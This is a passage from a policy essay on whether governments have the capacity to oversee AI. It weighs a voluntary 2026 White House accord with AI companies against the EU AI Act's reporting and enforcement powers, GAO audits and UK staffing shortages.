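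The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is a useful test of whether governments keep pace with AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that followed an alarming run of safety failures. The president called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The pact mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

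The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

- By 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
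- Also by 31 January, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Much of this supports the forum critic. The government met with the companies' leaders just after serious failures and asked for promises. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Officials did not need better software to write a binding rule or to publish the August framework.

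AI tools that help auditors read records faster are no use when agencies are unwilling to hand the records over. GAO spent 18 months examining how DOGE handled sensitive data. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage at all. One of the two was the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose own inspector general uses a chatbot to get through inspection records faster.

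The accord also shows how quickly a government can act when its leaders want something. The task force set dates nine weeks after the signing, and the last date is four months after the signing. The time horizon would roughly double in those four months. That schedule is much faster than any in the table of government processes, but the companies, not the government, have to do nearly all of the work.

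Under that division of labour, government still needs competence, because each company will choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. Somebody in government will have to judge whether an auditor was independent and looked at the right things, and whether a company's standards would have prevented this year's failures. Agencies that struggle to find experts to judge a bid will struggle with that too. Vaintrob had suggested voluntary arrangements with AI companies as a fallback if the federal government became too weak to act, and the accord looks a lot like that fallback.

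Britain's experience fits Vaintrob's view better. DSIT says it will carry out the committee's recommendations in full, departments want more of Consult than its engineers can supply, and deadlines are slipping because there are too few people.

The critic seems right that a lack of willingness is what currently holds back American regulation of AI. But a disaster or an election can change that within weeks, and agencies can't build competence that quickly. If Congress replaced the accord with a law next spring, the agencies enforcing it would start with the specialists they have now. Britain expects to need until 2030 to double its share of specialists. A government that begins to hire only after it decides to regulate will enforce its first rules badly, which gives opponents a reason to repeal them.

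The critic's warning about dependence still matters in deciding what to build. Officials who rely on a developer's product may become less willing to restrict it. Hiring people who understand the product carries less of that risk.

### Capacity that needs no AI

Reporting duties may be the easiest way for governments to learn what is happening. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute, so the Commission learns about the model without having to search for it. The American inventory also relies on a reporting duty, since an order, and later a law, required agencies to disclose their AI uses. Its gaps come mostly from what the instructions allow agencies to leave out.

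Legal powers let officials act on what they learn, and forecasts and summaries can't replace them. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own tests on the models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The American accord includes none of these powers, so if an auditor reports a serious fault, the company decides what to do about it.

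Parliament's pressure on DSIT took even fewer resources. The Public Accounts Committee asked for dates, wrote again when it was not satisfied, and published the replies, so anyone can now see that one deadline moved twice. GAO also used ordinary auditing methods to review AI purchases, reading 44 contracts and agreements and interviewing the officials responsible.

Funding and pay matter as much as technology. Brookings recommends offering longer-term jobs alongside the two-year posts in the administration's new Tech Force, because experts on short contracts leave just after learning how an agency works. Flexible funding helps agencies cope with the 18-month budget cycle. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which has received more than $1 billion from Congress, has paid for over 60 projects at 34 agencies, though some people criticize its application process. Britain plans to change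 its pay rules for digital specialists by the end of the financial year.

These measures also make AI tools more useful. A model can only compare reports that companies have to file, and its warnings matter only if an official has the authority to demand an explanation. In the chip shipment example, extra inspections helped far more than a screening tool that missed nothing. A regulator with little money would therefore benefit from hiring a few people who can test a model and question a company, and letting them decide which tools to buy.
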